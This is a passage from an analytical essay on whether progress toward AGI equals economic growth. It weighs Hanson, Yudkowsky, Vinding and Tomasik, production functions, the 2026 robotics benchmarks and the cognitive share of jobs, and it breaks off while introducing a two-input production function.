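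Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools lacked a property he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A better text editor helped Engelbart's programmers a little, but they still had the same brains. An AI that wrote a better AI would be improving the programmer. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

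Hanson also listed factors that affect the size of the winner's lead in such a race. Leads tend to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but no single group of farmers or factory owners eliminated all its rivals. Hanson attributes this difference mainly to information leaking much more easily by the time of farming and industry. If he is right, calling AI progress "growth" doesn't tell us whether it will be spread out, because that depends on how well developers keep secrets and how much they need each other.

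Hanson was still making this case in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode with Richard Hanania about whether a sudden superintelligence is likely (Hanson and Hanania, 2023). One of his arguments is that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly.

### Vinding's two senses and two models

Vinding distinguishes two senses of "intelligence". Intelligence 1 is individual cognitive abilities, the kind of thing that IQ tests measure. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Cognitive abilities are part of the ability to achieve goals, but sending a spaceship to the moon takes a good deal besides. Vinding thinks that much of the disagreement about the future of AI comes down to how large a part they are, and describes two extreme positions:

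| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Intelligence 2 that consists of Intelligence 1 | Very large | Rather modest |
| What holds back economic and technological growth | Human cognitive abilities, far more than anything else | Many things, including human cognitive abilities |
| How machines overtake people at the abilities that matter most for growth | Suddenly, perhaps in weeks or months | Gradually, over decades or centuries |
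| What happens to growth | The economy doubles in months, weeks or less | Growth continues roughly on trend |

Vinding puts Good and Yudkowsky close to Model 1 and François Chollet close to Model 2. Hanson is harder to place because he expects AI progress to involve the whole economy but also to make growth far faster.

Vinding favours Model 2, in which people belong to a large network of tools that they use to make more tools. If all the combustion engines had disappeared in 1950, growth would have stopped until somebody reinvented and replaced them, however clever people were. The network was already improving itself in 1500, when people used the best existing instruments to make better ones. This is the strongest support for the premise that progress comes from many separate innovations.

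Vinding also points out that the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s but only about 3 percent in the 2010s. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and data storage since about the middle of the twentieth century, and scientists and engineers use them all the time. He argues that if human cognition had been the main obstacle, growth should have risen as machines took over more of it. Vinding finds no earlier period in which the world economy doubled about three times, as it did between 1960 and 2021, and was growing more slowly at the end than at the beginning. Many technologies also have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps, for example, already work at around 90 percent efficiency. Vinding considers each of these points weak on its own but thinks that together they make an explosion unlikely. He thinks there is less than a 20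 percent chance that self-improving AI will lead to an economy that doubles in under a year.

The fall in growth rates is less informative than it looks, because slower population growth accounts for nearly half of the fall in total growth. The world's population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, but by only a little over 1 percent in the 2010s. A commenter on Vinding's essay argued that in the past, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, but the commenter argued that AI could restore it if money could buy artificial researchers. Vinding agrees that this is the most plausible route to explosive growth, but doubts that computer hardware could expand fast enough.

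The commenter also warned against extrapolating from a period in which machines are still behind. Suppose people's methods for a job improve by 5 percent a year, while a machine starts out half as good and improves by 20 percent a year. Employers use whichever is better, so performance rises by 5 percent a year until the machine catches up after about five years, and by 20 percent a year from then on. No one could have predicted the change from the earlier figures for the job. Vinding answers that machines overtake people at one task after another. If the changes come at different times in different tasks, the economy as a whole speeds up only gradually, if at all. This is a good answer as long as AI continues to replace people one task at a time, but it is weaker if a single system learns many of the remaining tasks at about the same time.

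Model 2 counts against the identity claim because it implies that machines could surpass people at every cognitive ability while growth stayed on trend. Such machines would qualify as AGI under any ability-based definition, but someone looking only at GDP might not notice that they had arrived.

### Growth without AI and AI without growth

Anyone who rejects goal-based definitions of AGI can reject the argument at the start. The argument also has a problem under any definition, because AGI is supposed to be a machine, while the capacity that grows with the economy belongs to a whole society.

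China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades after 1978, which made it roughly seventeen times as large, and hardly any of this growth needed AI. People moved from farms to factories, the country invested heavily in roads, power stations and machinery, and firms adopted methods that already existed abroad. This growth made China much better at achieving almost any goal, from treating the sick to putting people into orbit. Anyone who holds that general ability and economic growth are the same thing would therefore have to say that China had made enormous progress toward AGI, and would have to say so even if the country had had no computers.

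When an AI company builds a model as good as its rival's best, people say the company has made progress toward AGI, even though nobody can do anything new. This weakens the objection that China was only catching up, whereas AGI concerns what nobody can do yet.

There can also be AI without growth. If a laboratory built a system that could do any job but never used it, the capacity would exist but GDP would stay the same. GDP measures what people produce in a given year, which can differ a lot from what they could produce. In 2020 the world economy shrank by about 3 percent because of the pandemic, although cooks and pilots kept their skills when restaurants closed and flights stopped. AGI is not the same as potential output either, meaning what an economy could produce if it used everything it had, because potential output also depends on physical assets such as mines and harbours.

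GDP also leaves out achievements that have no price, such as bringing up one's own children. If a mathematician finds a proof that people may have sought for centuries and posts it online, GDP is the same as if the mathematician had spent the week on a minor paper for the same salary. GDP can also rise because something has gone wrong. Cleaning a beach after an oil spill adds to GDP, even though residents would have preferred that the spill never happened.

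A simpler objection is that AI systems have improved enormously since 2022, while the world economy has kept growing at roughly 3 percent a year. If progress toward AGI were identical to economic growth, the two would have to speed up and slow down together. The economy may respond to AI progress later, but a delayed effect of that progress would still be distinct from it.

### The production function

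Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the relation between intelligence and output in October 2008. Yudkowsky had proposed dividing a system's optimization power, its ability to bring about unlikely outcomes it prefers, by the resources it uses. Hanson replied that this made little sense and suggested a production function, a formula that calculates a system's output on a task from its inputs and features. An economist can then ask how much the output rises when one input or feature changes and the rest stay the same.

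Suppose a delivery firm has 10 vans that each deliver 50 parcels a day, for a total of 500. It could deliver 600 by buying two more vans or by planning better routes so that each van delivers 60. Output grows by 20 percent either way, but only the better routes reflect an improvement in cognition. Someone who knew only the totals couldn't tell which had happened. Each change also makes the other more valuable, since an extra van adds 50 parcels a day with the old routes and 60 with the new ones.

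Hanson's suggestion makes it harder to claim that general ability is the same thing as economic growth. In a production function, cognition helps determine output, but so do vans, fuel and roads. Growth can come from any of them, so it can't be the same thing as an improvement in cognition. Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which inputs and features count as a system's intelligence.

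The usual division of inputs into capital and labour doesn't separate physical work from thinking, because a driver's labour includes both lifting boxes and choosing a route. A professor of economics who commented on the post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* proposes dividing production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information, whether a person or a machine does it. The van and the driver's muscles would be hardware, while the driver's sense of direction and the route-planning program would be software. One could then at least ask how much of the growth in deliveries came from better information processing.

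In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would do much better than dividing by resources. Production functions work best when inputs and outputs come in interchangeable units, such as vans and parcels. Information usually doesn't, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, it is unclear how many units went in or came out. Market prices also can't be used to answer a question such as "How smart is a human economy?", because the economy itself sets them and a more capable system might value everything differently.

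Yudkowsky also pointed out that all the evidence about what employers will pay for a higher IQ comes from comparing people with other people. He asked, "how much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?"

In a post the next day, Yudkowsky turned to how steel and rubber become cars. According to a reader's comment on *Seq Rerun Intelligence in Economics*, a page for discussing old posts, economists mostly assume that anybody can get the expertise to build a car at about the same price. The reader doubted this because Cadillac tried to win customers from Mercedes but couldn't make a car they liked as much. Yudkowsky was more interested in what all car makers have in common. If you trace any car's design back far enough, you find people whose brains have much the same structure. Economists can usually ignore that structure because it is the same in every economy they study.

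### A shared mechanism

One commenter on Hanson's 2011 post agreed that a general theory of betterness was hopeless, because whatever makes a better cup of tea won't make a better car. But the commenter denied that this has any bearing on intelligence, and argued that a brain has mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, so improving those mechanisms could improve every kind. Hanson held that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but are unlikely to add great power.

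Memory is a plausible example of what the commenter meant. Someone who remembered twice as much of what they read would probably do better at law, medicine and history, although the subjects have little in common. But the contrast with betterness is only partial, because growth has also had some widely shared causes. Cheap electricity, for example, improves factories, hospitals and kitchens.

The general factor in IQ scores doesn't settle the dispute, because Hanson can explain it without a general mechanism. He thinks a brain consists of many separate modules and that most mental tasks use a lot of them. Suppose there are 100 modules, all unrelated, and each task uses 60. Any two tasks then share at least 20 modules, so people who do well at one tend to do well at the other. To make somebody better at everything, you would still have to improve the modules one by one.

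AI research since 2011 has mostly supported the commenter. Developers train a language model largely by having it predict text, yet it gains a wide range of abilities, and larger training runs have tended to improve many of them together. Developers achieved this without a deep theory of intelligence. Another commenter had predicted in reply to Hanson that they wouldn't need one, because once a mind is in a computer, its makers can change something, test whether it now runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does.

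Hanson was right about other things. The models learned from text written by millions of people, and they run on chips produced by a worldwide industry. Several companies have built models of similar ability, and all of them still do a lot of separate work on particular skills. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. So even if cognition has a shared mechanism, improving it can be very expensive and involve many firms.

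### The argument from human brains

Vinding and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the fact that human brains have barely changed during the history of economic growth. Vinding notes that people's brains are no larger or more advanced than they were 20,000 years ago, and that some groups at that time may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Better brains therefore can't explain why people became richer, and Vinding gives most of the credit to tools and culture.

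Yudkowsky argues that the same history shows only what happens when brains don't improve. Farming, science and computers made people much more productive, but people couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their brains' basic methods. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so he expects its abilities to grow much faster than those of human societies have.

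Both are partly right. If all the cars in a race have the same engine, the result depends on other things, such as the drivers and the tyres, but a better engine would still make a difference. Similarly, we can't learn from economic history what better brains are worth, because no economy has ever had brains better than human ones.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence of what happens when brains do change. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*. He infers that large gains in cognition did not require exponentially more natural selection, though he calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Our ancestors' brains also grew, but in a note introducing the paper on LessWrong, Yudkowsky warns against reading this as a direct measure of how intelligence rises with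 brain size. The growth suggests instead that extra brain tissue was becoming more worthwhile, presumably because its wiring had improved.

The modern brain is good evidence against the premise that progress has always come from many separate innovations. People can do algebra, compose music and write software, although their ancestors didn't evolve specifically for any of these. Tomasik sees this as evidence against the view that every ability needs its own design. But he adds that one person isolated from society probably couldn't have worked out general relativity in a lifetime. Hanson similarly says that human brain modules aren't very different from those of other primates, and that people advanced further because they could share innovations.

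Even if Hanson is right, learning from other people is a cognitive ability that a change in brains made possible. That change has contributed to almost everything people have achieved since, which is very close to what the commenter meant by a shared mechanism. But a general improvement in cognition can take a very long time to affect the economy. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed.

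### Explosion and speedup

Even if cognition has a mechanism that machines can improve, the result could still be ordinary growth at a faster rate. Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup. His example of a speedup is a 1998 paper in which Hanson models an economy where computers can run copies of scanned human brains. Anyone with money can then buy skilled labour as easily as machinery, and world output doubles within months, even though none of the copies has to be more intelligent than the person it came from. An intelligence explosion could also happen without faster growth, at least for a while. If a program rewrote itself over a weekend and became far more intelligent than any human, that would be an intelligence explosion, but GDP would not yet have changed.

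Yudkowsky describes what an explosion requires using k, a number from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an improvement of 1 leads to further improvements of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first produces an improvement about 117 times as large as the first.

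Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- If k is below 1, AI progress fizzles out. Each gain uses up the easy discoveries, and even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth building.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it.
- If k is well above 1 and each round is short, a single AI can improve enormously before anybody builds another chip factory.

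The speed of growth depends heavily on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that arrive late. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In an economy, a round of reinvestment can include building a factory or training an engineer, which takes years. An AI that improved its own software could skip those steps, at least until it ran out of improvements that needed only software.

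Tomasik is more doubtful that self-improvement would change much. He describes the usual argument with two equations, in which I is the intelligence of AI systems, t is time, and c and r are constants:

While people do the research: dI/dt = c

Once AI does it: dI/dt = r × I

In the first equation, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. In the second, it rises in proportion to its current level, so growth is exponential. But exponential growth can be slow for a long time. Suppose intelligence starts at 1. If people add 10 points a year, it reaches 501 after 50 years. If AI improves itself by 5 percent a year, it reaches only about 11 in the same time and takes roughly 150 years to catch up with the human researchers. Tomasik also asks why the rate should stay proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder as the systems become more complicated.

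Tomasik thinks AI self-improvement resembles economic growth. The economy already reinvests its output, and engineers already use computers to design better computers, yet neither process has led to explosive growth. He considers speed the best argument against this view. A machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and its owners could copy it. Hanson replies that faster minds would raise output once but would not necessarily make it keep growing faster. That one-time rise could still be very large, and Tomasik accepts that it might change the balance of power between people and machines.

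### What survives of the identity claim

A weaker claim about societies is reasonably sound. If "intelligence" means everything that helps a society achieve its goals, then growth in output per person roughly measures how quickly intelligence is improving, though it misses goals that have no price and capacity that goes unused. Vinding's second sense of the word is of this kind. But what is true of intelligence in this sense may not be true of the machines that AI companies are building.

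Hanson's warning also still holds, because it doesn't depend on AGI and growth being identical. Being good at virtually any goal is a result that may have many causes. Anyone who predicts that a machine will suddenly become better at everything should be able to say what would have to improve and why it would improve quickly. The success of language models helps answer the first question, but it helps much less with the second.

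Past economic growth does not show that progress must be gradual, because growth has itself sped up. A blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, and added that observation is a better guide than imagination. But the observed record includes a large acceleration. By the estimates Vinding uses, the world economy took about 2,300 years to double three times before 1715, and only about 60 years to do so after 1960. Someone who predicted in 1700 that industry would be just more economic growth would have been right, but would probably have had no idea how much the world was about to change.

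AI progress is related to growth in roughly the same way as education is. Better education usually makes a country richer, and richer countries can afford more education, but a country can also get richer by finding oil, and graduates can be unemployed. How closely AI progress and growth are connected depends partly on whether AI researchers are improving only cognition or also the other things people need to achieve their goals.

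## Does AI research aim only at cognition?

One reply to the identity claim is that AI researchers are trying to improve cognition, whereas an economy can grow because almost anything has improved, from welding to property law. The argument goes like this:

1. AI research improves cognitive abilities.
2. These abilities are only part of what lets people and societies reach their goals, as Vinding's two senses of "intelligence" imply.
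3. AI progress therefore differs from economic growth, because it improves a narrower range of things.
4. Whether AI progress leads to machines that can expertly pursue virtually any objective depends on how far better cognition improves everything else.

AGI can be read narrowly, as a machine with expert cognition of every kind, or broadly, as a machine that can expertly pursue virtually any objective. A machine that met only the narrow standard could work out how to end a famine but could not carry out the plan, which the broad standard would also require. How much the two readings differ in practice depends on the size of the spillovers, meaning the gains that better artificial cognition causes elsewhere. If spillovers are very large, expert cognition soon brings whatever else the machine needs, and the two readings describe nearly the same machine. If they are small, a company could build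 AGI in the narrow sense that still could not expertly pursue most physical objectives.

### What laboratories train and measure

Most of what AI companies do fits the claim that they aim at cognition. They train language models mainly on text, pictures and computer code, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their tests fit the claim too. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI and other companies use results on ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzles with coloured squares, to guide how they develop new models. OpenAI emphasised programming and controlling computers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two large tests based on paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, leave out physical jobs.

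Researchers may have concentrated on cognition because everything else was too hard, so their focus doesn't show that they want only cognition. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. Scientific American gives the examples of folding laundry and twisting doorknobs, which most robots still could not do long after computers could do complicated mathematics.

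Moravec explained this paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people inherit highly refined abilities that they use without noticing. Algebra is only a few thousand years old, and it feels difficult because the human brain isn't adapted to it. A machine may need much less computation to do algebra than to catch a ball. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) mention that language models have another advantage because they can learn from text on the scale of the whole internet. The internet has no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to squeeze an egg.

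The physical tasks in Moravec's paradox are difficult mostly because of the cognition they require. Twisting a doorknob takes very little strength, and a cheap motor can supply it. The hard part is seeing where the knob is, judging how to grip it and noticing when the hand slips. People process this information without being aware of it, so it is easy to mistake the paradox for a contrast between thinking and physical work.

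The difficulty of physical tasks seems to have changed what people mean by AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare and tell jokes. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with internet access. Science News describes a still narrower definition that covers only the economically valuable part of that computer work.

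The history of these definitions is mixed. Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure never required a body, and OpenAI's 2018 charter doesn't mention computers. But if many people dropped physical tasks from their definitions because robots were disappointing, then "AI research aims at cognition" partly describes where the research succeeded. The definitions could widen again if robots improve.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) criticise the narrowing of AGI to cognitive tasks. They note that Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of *Levels of AGI* without explaining why, although such tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Anyone can see, for example, whether a robot has made a cup of coffee. In their view, ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement that influences which machines companies build. This is fair criticism of a definition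 that is supposed to be neutral, but someone can also leave out physical tasks to track cognitive progress separately, without thinking that physical work matters less.

### Robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind wants its AI to do physical work as well as office work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes teaching robots to control their whole bodies, use their fingers precisely and work in teams. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that accurate spatial reasoning "is not enough" because robots must also think fast enough for the physical world. Unlike a chess program, which can take a minute over a move, a robot has to react to a falling glass before it lands.

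In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), its success rate was 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20 to 30 percent faster. According to another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), success rates rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

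Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent, but Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or whether the robot kept up with the line. A small failure rate can matter a lot in a factory. If the 96 percent applied to single brackets and a car needed 20 of them, the robot would get a whole set right only 44 percent of the time (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44).

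Gemini Robotics 2.5 is specialised for robots, but the more surprising results come from language models sold mainly for work on computers. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep from these only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

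OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model always walked the robot to its destination when it had nothing to carry. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading dishes and laundry was much harder, which is consistent with Moravec's paradox. In 90 attempts by all the models together, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

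Language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that they mostly failed at moving a robot's joints themselves, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a ready-made controller. By November, general language models ranked first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground has followed five sets of tasks since January 2025. The share of these tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in three months.

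Specialised systems were still better at some physical tasks. 新智元's Chinese report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in the autumn in which four language models beat specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to one of those controllers at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

Language models' success in robotics looks like a spillover from computer work to physical work. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's skill at designing 3D objects on a computer made people wonder whether it could also control robots. An OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good.

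A simulated washing machine doesn't break as a real one can, and Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Past forecasts about robots also give reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an analyst who thought in 1983 that a real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every South Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

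### Is controlling a robot a cognitive task?

The robotics results are strong evidence that AI research doesn't aim only at desk work, but weaker evidence that it doesn't aim only at cognition. Google DeepMind supplied the software that turned camera images into movements, while Apptronik built the body. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the body would be part of the environment, like a construction company's crane.

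Letting a person operate a robot by remote control is one way to find out what the robot lacks. If the person can make it load a washing machine, its body is good enough and it lacks cognition. If the person can't, the robot needs better hands, motors or sensors.

A set of challenges for humanoid robots provides some evidence of this kind. Their designer expected tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do without them. The company Physical Intelligence managed both tasks with cameras alone. In its method, a person operates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. This works only if the operator can do the task with that robot, so the robots' bodies must already have been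 good enough for both tasks.

Better robot bodies would still help with other tasks. A longer-lasting battery or a more sensitive fingertip improves a robot without improving its cognition. Most people would probably call such an invention ordinary technical progress, even if the inventor worked for an AI company. So it is roughly true that AI research aims at cognition, if cognition includes the unconscious kind that guides a hand. But companies that also design robot bodies, chips and power supplies do not aim only at cognition.

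### Building a bridge

A specific example makes it easier to test the claim that cognition is only part of achieving goals. Suppose a town wants a road bridge over its river.

| Step | What needs cognition | What else the town needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a site | Forecasting traffic, comparing routes | A drilling rig to take samples of the riverbed |
| Design the bridge | Calculating loads, drawing plans | In many places, the signature of a licensed engineer |
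| Raise the money | Estimating costs, drafting contracts | Taxpayers or lenders willing to pay |
| Get permission | Predicting floods, writing applications | Consent from officials and landowners |
| Build it | Scheduling, steering cranes, spotting mistakes | Steel, concrete, machines, fuel, a crew and tolerable weather |
| Open it | Interpreting measurements from a load test | Heavy lorries for the test, and drivers who trust the result |

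Every step requires cognition, and none requires only cognition. An excellent artificial engineer could improve the whole project, since a better design might use less steel and a better schedule might keep the cranes busy. But concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however clever the person waiting for it. (A very good chemist might find a mixture that hardens sooner, and whether cheap cognition can generally get round physical limits like this is a further question.)

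Some of the obstacles exist because other people have their own goals. A farmer who refuses to sell a field may understand the plans perfectly but want to keep the field. An official may accept that an AI system's calculations are usually right, but still want a human engineer whom the town can hold responsible if the bridge falls. Better cognition can help to find a compromise or earn a good reputation, though the reputation will take time.

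A machine can succeed at its own task without helping with the larger goal. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes an article by Samuel Greengard about care homes in Japan that tried robots. The staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, which increased their workload, and they typically stopped using the robots within a few days.

Some objectives, such as proving a theorem, require little besides cognition, while others, such as lifting a piano, require very little cognition. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman provided a useful, though indirect, estimate of how much paid work depends on cognition. They used American surveys about what people do in each occupation and excluded occupations that typically require tasks like working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. The remaining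 occupations accounted for 37 percent of American jobs and 46 percent of wages, but only about 19 percent of jobs in construction.

A machine that could do all of this desk work and nothing else would cover slightly less than half of all work, measured by either jobs or wages. It would therefore fall short of the charter's "most economically valuable work", even if it were very general at such work.

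The estimate is a rough proxy for the share of work that is cognitive, for several reasons:

- Dingel and Neiman were asking where people can work. A judge's work is almost entirely cognitive, for instance, but most trials take place in a courtroom.
- They classified whole occupations, so a job that is half desk work counts as either entirely possible at home or not possible at all.
- They called the 37 percent an upper limit, because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult.
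- Remote work can depend on more than cognition. A client may pay for a therapist on a video call partly because the therapist is human.
- Physical jobs contain a lot of cognition. A crane operator sits still for most of the day, watching, judging distances and deciding when to stop.

The last point matters most for AI because, if software could do what the crane operator's brain does, cheaper cognition would affect many of the 63 percent of jobs that people can't do from home. Close to 100 percent of work must be partly cognitive, and probably well below 37 percent is purely cognitive. Neither figure measures how much output would rise if cognition improved.

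### Can thinking be separated from acting?

Some critics would reject the division between cognition and everything else. Their argument, the embodiment objection, is that thinking develops through acting, so a machine can't master cognition first and then apply it to the world. A child, for example, learns about weight, balance and cause by dropping spoons and falling over. If the objection is right, expert cognition without a body may be impossible.

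In the simulated contest, for example, one model recognised a pot but grasped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told the model to hold the handles, it lifted the pot easily with both hands. A person who has carried pots doesn't need that advice, but the model did, because its knowledge of pots didn't include how to pick one up.

The same testers found that seeing the results of its own actions helps a model to plan. When they stopped telling it how far its movements had missed their targets, its success rate at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent. It also needed more than twice as many planning decisions, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. (Both times are dreadful by human standards.)

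Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a larger gap between words and actions. They gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in the text versions. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the results show that a written test can greatly overestimate a model's judgement in a physical setting.

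All this supports a moderate version of the objection, that acting requires cognitive abilities that written tests don't measure. Some critics go further and deny that skills learned without a robot can help much with controlling one, but their case is weaker. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Greengard also quotes, said, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The language models of late 2026 make this claim hard to defend, although Brooks could answer that practice with images and 3D design helped them more than language did.

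People can also keep expert cognition without being able to act on it directly. An engineer who becomes paralysed after an accident can still design a bridge. This example doesn't show that expertise can develop without a body, because the engineer had a working body while learning about the world. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, compares robots to the digital tools that AI agents already use and suggests that agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot. The essay also notes that agents are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt somebody.

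Even the strong version of the objection would not make the identity claim true. If thinking and moving a hand are inseparable, AI research has to improve both. AI progress would then be broader, but it still would not include the steel in a robot's hand or the permission to build with it.

### Whether AI research has a single target

Another objection is that AI research has no definite aim. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the field should not organise itself around AGI, a contested concept, and describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse.

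One trap is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. Gubrud's automated factories and Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities are an example. Another is "presuming value-neutrality", which means treating a decision about what is worth building as purely technical. "Generality debt" means relying on a system's generality to put off hard decisions about what it is for. The remaining traps are bad science, goals that win support for reasons other than merit, and the exclusion of people and disciplines that should have a say.

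Their description of the field is largely right. A researcher who predicts the shapes of proteins and one who improves speech recognition may have no common goal, and neither has to care about AGI. But the reply to the identity claim requires only that most of these researchers are improving some form of information processing, and both of them are. Economic growth doesn't have a single target either. Bakers and bridge builders pursue their own aims, and statisticians use prices to add up the results. AI research has no equally accepted way to add up its results, so it is much harder to say how fast the field as a whole is progressing.

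The claim that researchers should not aim at AGI is a recommendation, so it could be good advice even if many of them do. Several large companies say that AGI is their goal, and their spending affects the whole field. A defender of the goal could point out that general models have often been useful in ways their makers didn't plan, as GPT-6 Astra was with robots. A laboratory that had funded only narrowly specified projects might never have discovered that use. But this is an argument for building general systems, which people can do without agreeing on a definition of AGI or treating it as the purpose of their field.

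Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues recommend pursuing more specific goals, using a variety of approaches, and involving more disciplines and communities. If researchers followed this advice, AI research would probably become harder to distinguish from other ways of improving the world. A team trying to reduce tuberculosis deaths might begin with software that reads chest X-rays. It would soon find that some clinics need portable X-ray machines, a reliable supply of drugs, and nurses whom patients trust enough to come back for six months of treatment.

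## Can cheap cognition make up for scarce physical inputs?

A clinic with an excellent AI radiologist but no X-ray machine can't diagnose tuberculosis. If the clinic has one old machine, the software can help a great deal by reading blurred images and picking out the patients who most need a scan. Cognition then partly makes up for the lack of equipment. The size of the spillovers to other sectors depends largely on how often cognition can make up for scarce physical inputs in this way.

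Better cognition might also help people invent better equipment. But suppose for now that nobody invents anything, so people can use cheap cognition only to get more out of existing technology or to build more of it.

### Two inputs and one number

Economists often use this production function when output depends on two inputs:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is output.
- C is cognitive input, meaning the amount of thinking, whether people or machines do it.
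- P is physical input, such as machines, materials, energy and manual work.
- a is the weight of cognition, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

This is the formula Fourati used to combine test scores, with inputs in place of scores. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead of ρ:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms raise the ratio of thinking to physical inputs by about σ percent.

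Suppose that a is 0.5 and P stays at 1 while cognitive input rises a thousandfold. Output starts at 1 and then depends heavily on σ:

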